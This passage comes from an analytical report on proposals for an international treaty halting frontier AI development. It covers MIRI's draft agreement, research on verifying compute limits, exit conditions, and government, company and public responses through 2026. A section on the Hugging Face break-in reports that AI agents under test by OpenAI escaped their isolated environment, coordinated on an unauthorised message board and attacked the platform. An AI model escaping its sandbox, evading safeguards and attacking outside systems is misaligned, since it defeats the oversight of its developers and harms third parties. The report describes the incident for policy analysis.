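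A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, twice as long as in Miotti's draft, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The other members might be able to enforce this requirement against a small state, but if the United States or China left and kept its chips, they could enforce it only by confronting a nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign all this at once, so they sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information on their most consequential systems every year and warn each other of large training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate the training ban and test ways of verifying it, and the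 full agreement would follow in the fourth. This resembles the history of arms control, but the stages have no dates, and frontier AI would keep advancing during the first three.

### Whether inspectors could verify it

Research on verification is fairly encouraging about large data centres but much less so about small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, if they had the political will. Most of the technical methods needed years of development, but physical inspections could often substitute for them.

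*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. States could start on the last three fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work. The chip and device layers need substantial research before they could stop a determined state from getting around them. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their optimism does not extend to clusters near MIRI's limit of 16.

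Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked which part of a verification system would fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. They expect monitoring of declared sites to hold up because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible because so few companies can make them. Finding chips already in circulation is the weak point. Satellites reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which is over 600 times MIRI's limit. Sales records help, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, so the real difficulties, which include legal and political resistance, are greater.

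Article V of the draft gives the parties only 120 days to find all chip clusters, but MIRI's own timetable allows until the second year to register the smallest. It allows one day for clusters of more than 10,000 chips and ten days for those above 1,000.

Governments could test some of these methods before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks such as video inspections of data centres and short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips. American officials could use them to enforce existing export controls and learn what works. However, an exporter has leverage over its customers that the United States would not have over China as an equal partner in a treaty.

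Restrictions on research are harder to verify than restrictions on chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible mechanisms and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated code reviews to work best for known organisations. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which makes verification more manageable. But Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and MIRI's agreement would leave up to 16 unmonitored. Researchers do need larger clusters to confirm that an idea works at scale, and inspectors would be more likely to notice that work.

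Scher expects criminal penalties to cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, an estimate he calls speculative. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but no scientists who might reveal it. He is unsure how easy verification would be.

### What the drafters concede

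Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable general AI during the halt, which could last decades. People could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, but this would only partly offset the loss. The United States would also give up its technological lead, since its companies could keep selling their current models but not build better ones.

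Inspections could leak secrets, because American and Chinese officials would examine code and data in each other's facilities, some of which do military or intelligence work. The draft allows for more limited physical access at sensitive sites, but a rival would most want to inspect those sites.

The risk of authoritarian abuse is the most troubling of these drawbacks. Governments would track chips, interview researchers and monitor where they work, and a repressive state could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first group to build a controllable superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could gain unrivalled power. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

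### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an expert consensus that the methods work, but the draft's articles do not include them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and also found none with specific conditions that would end the treaty entirely. Most of their exit clauses cover withdrawal by a single state.

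Good conditions for lifting a treaty's limits are difficult to write. One might, for instance, require a model that never gives harmful answers under attack. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty with that condition might have lifted its limits too early.

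Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

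The two designs differ most when governments disagree. Finke's limits would expire even if AI were still dangerous, while MIRI's would continue until both the United States and China agreed to relax them, even if AI had become safe. A government that doubts the danger will find Finke's version easier to sign, but companies could spend the five years preparing to race again.

Some supporters of international control object that MIRI's draft lacks an exit plan. They would let developers continue, under supervision, up to the most capable systems that people can still control, and use those systems for safety research. They doubt that an agreement could survive for decades, so they want that research done quickly. Defenders of the draft reply that its governing bodies could relax the limits once developers had a convincing case for safety, and could approve extra compute for safety experiments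 in the meantime. They add that more detailed conditions would be guesswork today. The critics answer that if a governing body approved development case by case, it would be running the supervised development they already favour.

Both sides expect development to resume under supervision but disagree about how much evidence that should require. The critics would accept proof that people can control a system. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of controlling early human-level systems, and they call relying on them to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble. But their ban on research could slow the alignment work that would allow the halt to end, and this delay would do the most harm if the agreement collapsed early.

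## How governments have responded

The organisers of the October 2023 letter had asked governments to set up a working group on a treaty at the Bletchley Park summit, but governments did not do so. Instead, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together, but the declaration is voluntary and does not limit training. The summit also backed an international review of the science led by Bengio, the letter's most prominent signatory.

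Later summits made no progress toward a treaty. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk limits and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. That resembles a conditional pause, but each company chose its own limits and no outsider could enforce them. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even the closing statement.

The United Nations has meanwhile set up two permanent forums, neither of which can restrict a developer. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which states discuss rules, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*.

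### After the Hugging Face break-in

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Campaigners for a treaty, who had until then relied mostly on forecasts and surveys, could now cite an actual incident.

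On 4 September Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, suggested an international AI supervisor modelled on the IAEA. On 8 September British MPs introduced a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) cites both as signs of momentum.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Musk has said he builds AI because the race would go on without him, which is consistent with his support. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Amodei's essay was an appeal to competitors, and praising it did not oblige any of them to act.

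### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Norway and Finland led a joint statement on frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems, a fair description of the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories make three requests:

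- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation;
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

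The first request, for mandatory testing before deployment, would apply too late to have prevented the attack that prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the rule might have required that kind of test. It is also odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, since only a legislature can make testing compulsory.

The institution is the closest that a group of governments has come to the compliance commission in the October letter. It would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. But the letter's commission would check whether states respected limits on training compute. The leaders propose no such limits, so their institution would have much less to verify. Unlike a compute threshold, its capability threshold would not become obsolete as algorithms improve, but states would meet only after someone had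 built the model. The statement does not commit them to do anything at that meeting.

Counts of the signatories vary. The text published on 21 September carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The statement remained open for signature, and the next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 24 September, the Future of Life Institute's president gave the number as 22 countries in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

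The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not endorse the statement, and Britain, France, Japan and India were also not signatories on 22 September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had nevertheless said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

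### Trump's refusal and the companies' appeal

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and he compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). He also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He added that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier, after Amodei's essay, he had called the existential threat a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

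The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, took the opposite view on the same day, calling for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. President Macron of France wanted countries to pool money and computing power to develop an open-source frontier model, so that nobody would depend on the great powers. This version of the "CERN for AI" would add another frontier developer without restraining the existing ones.

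On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council at a session organised by France. According to Aguirre, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The briefing has no legal effect, and the measures they requested would leave companies free to train models of any size. The Security Council could impose binding limits, though the United States or China could veto them.

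### China's position and the talks with Washington

China has been more open to international rules than the United States, though only in general terms. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's statement does not limit how fast China can train models, and neither position amounts to an offer to accept a compute cap.

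The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks at a summit in May 2026. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

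Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is not clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

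Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow development. The incident channel is a smaller step than the advance warnings of training runs in MIRI's staged plan, because it deals with problems that have already occurred.

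The Shenzhen meeting added an agreement on military use. Bessent said that the leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described the rule as covering "major military actions", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule limited to major actions would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller ones. Under either description, the rule covers how armed forces use AI and does not restrict training.

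Terminology is also a problem for a treaty. Trump has decided that the US government will call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that China had agreed to the term. But ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the September agreement, and the Chinese one has "AI" where the American one has "SI". Under the US usage, a treaty banning superintelligence would ban all AI. Negotiators would need a technical definition, and a usable one would probably have to rely on compute, as MIRI's draft does.

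### National bills and the Paris Call

Some legislators want to ban superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. The British Artificial Superintelligence Bill was still before the House of Commons at the start of November. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His bill goes further than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban.

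Courts can enforce national laws, unlike declarations, but only against companies in their territory. The British bill could therefore do little about frontier AI, most of which is developed in the United States and China. The American bill would apply to the leading developers but leave their Chinese rivals free to continue their work.

France took a different route on 9 November, when Macron brought governments and companies together behind the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations had signed by the end of the day. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and the civil-society organisations included Bengio's LawZero. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not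 list Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer as a signatory.

The companies that signed Macron's Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking effective enforcement.

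CeSIA's complaint is fair. The declaration commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so how much it requires depends on what each authority has done. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, which did not sign.

The table compares the year's main initiatives on the two points that matter most to the treaty's supporters.

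| Initiative in 2026 | Legally binding? | Limits on training? |
|---|---|---|
| Wildberger's agency (4 September) | No, only a proposal | None set; would depend on the agency's mandate |
| British Artificial Superintelligence Bill (8 September) | In Britain, if Parliament passes it | A ban on superintelligence |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September) | No | None |
| Security Council briefing (23 September) | No | None |
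| Sanders bill (23 September) | In the United States, if Congress passes it | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September) | No | None |
| Paris Call (9 November) | No | None |

### Public pressure

The campaigners' demands are much closer to the October letter than anything governments have signed. Before the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, 153 German professors, including the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Peter Scholze, signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement. More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

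The demonstrations have been small. About 90 people attended PauseAI's rally at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November, by the organisers' count. They wanted Germany to start negotiating a treaty with other EU members and partners such as Britain. PauseAI's French branch and the group Stop The AI Race called a march through Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand that Trump and Xi agree to end the race. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

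*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a PauseAI rally on 21 November drew about 1,000 people and that hundreds marched through London on 5 December. The march had wider aims, including a halt to the expansion of data centres. Opposition to data centres may attract people who care little about superintelligence, but a government could satisfy some of them with planning rules without discussing a treaty.

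Polls suggest that far more people share the campaigners' worries than join their marches. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who want a condition with people who want a permanent ban, and it does not show how many would still agree if a rival country carried on. The Future of Life Institute itself campaigns for such limits, which is another reason to examine how the question was worded.

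### The dispute over feasibility

The recurring political objections are that a treaty would bring global control, that it would give up a lead, and that rivals would not comply. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" expresses the first. He seems to object to worldwide institutions more than to all agreements, since he made deals on AI with Xi in September and November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he again opposed global regulation in Shenzhen, on the same day that he discussed safety with Xi. An agreement between two countries, like MIRI's, therefore looks easier for him to accept than a UN agency. China, however, has expressed openness to oversight through the UN. MIRI's agreement would also require American companies to admit Chinese inspectors, which anyone worried about foreign control would probably dislike even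 more than a UN agency.

Bessent is the clearest advocate of keeping the lead. He argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. The argument is serious for cyberattacks, where the defender benefits from having the better model. It is weaker for loss of control, because building a system first does not protect a laboratory that cannot control it. The Hugging Face agents came from one of the leading American companies.

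Distrust on both sides supports the third objection. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted AI talks because it fears losing the race, and they expect it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips.

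Those restrictions may also erode the concentrated chip supply that verification would rely on. Bessent has seen a "paucity of orders" from China even for the chips it is still allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply chain. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but foreign suppliers cannot count the chips it learns to make itself.

In reply, supporters cite the history of arms control. Guterres reminded the General Assembly that Cold War rivals had recognised "the need to manage shared existential risks" despite their hostility. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow is a mixed precedent. The superpowers agreed to it in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they did not agree to the first limits on their long-range missiles until 1972. The test ban was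 easier to conclude partly because each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, whereas a training run in a data centre is much harder to recognise from outside.

Their other argument is that acting alone achieves very little, and recent evidence supports it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model, and competition may not be the only reason the effect is so small, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. Still, a company that delays alone for so small a benefit has little reason to do it again unless others join in.

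Countries other than the United States and China have more influence than their absence from the AI frontier suggests. Aguirre wants every country to bar AI companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements, which governments could do without American or Chinese permission. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris Call, could use ASML's monopoly as leverage. A coalition with those powers could make it hard to stay outside a treaty. But its members would first have to agree on a specific limit, and they would risk retaliation from the United States, which many of them depend on for AI models and military protection.
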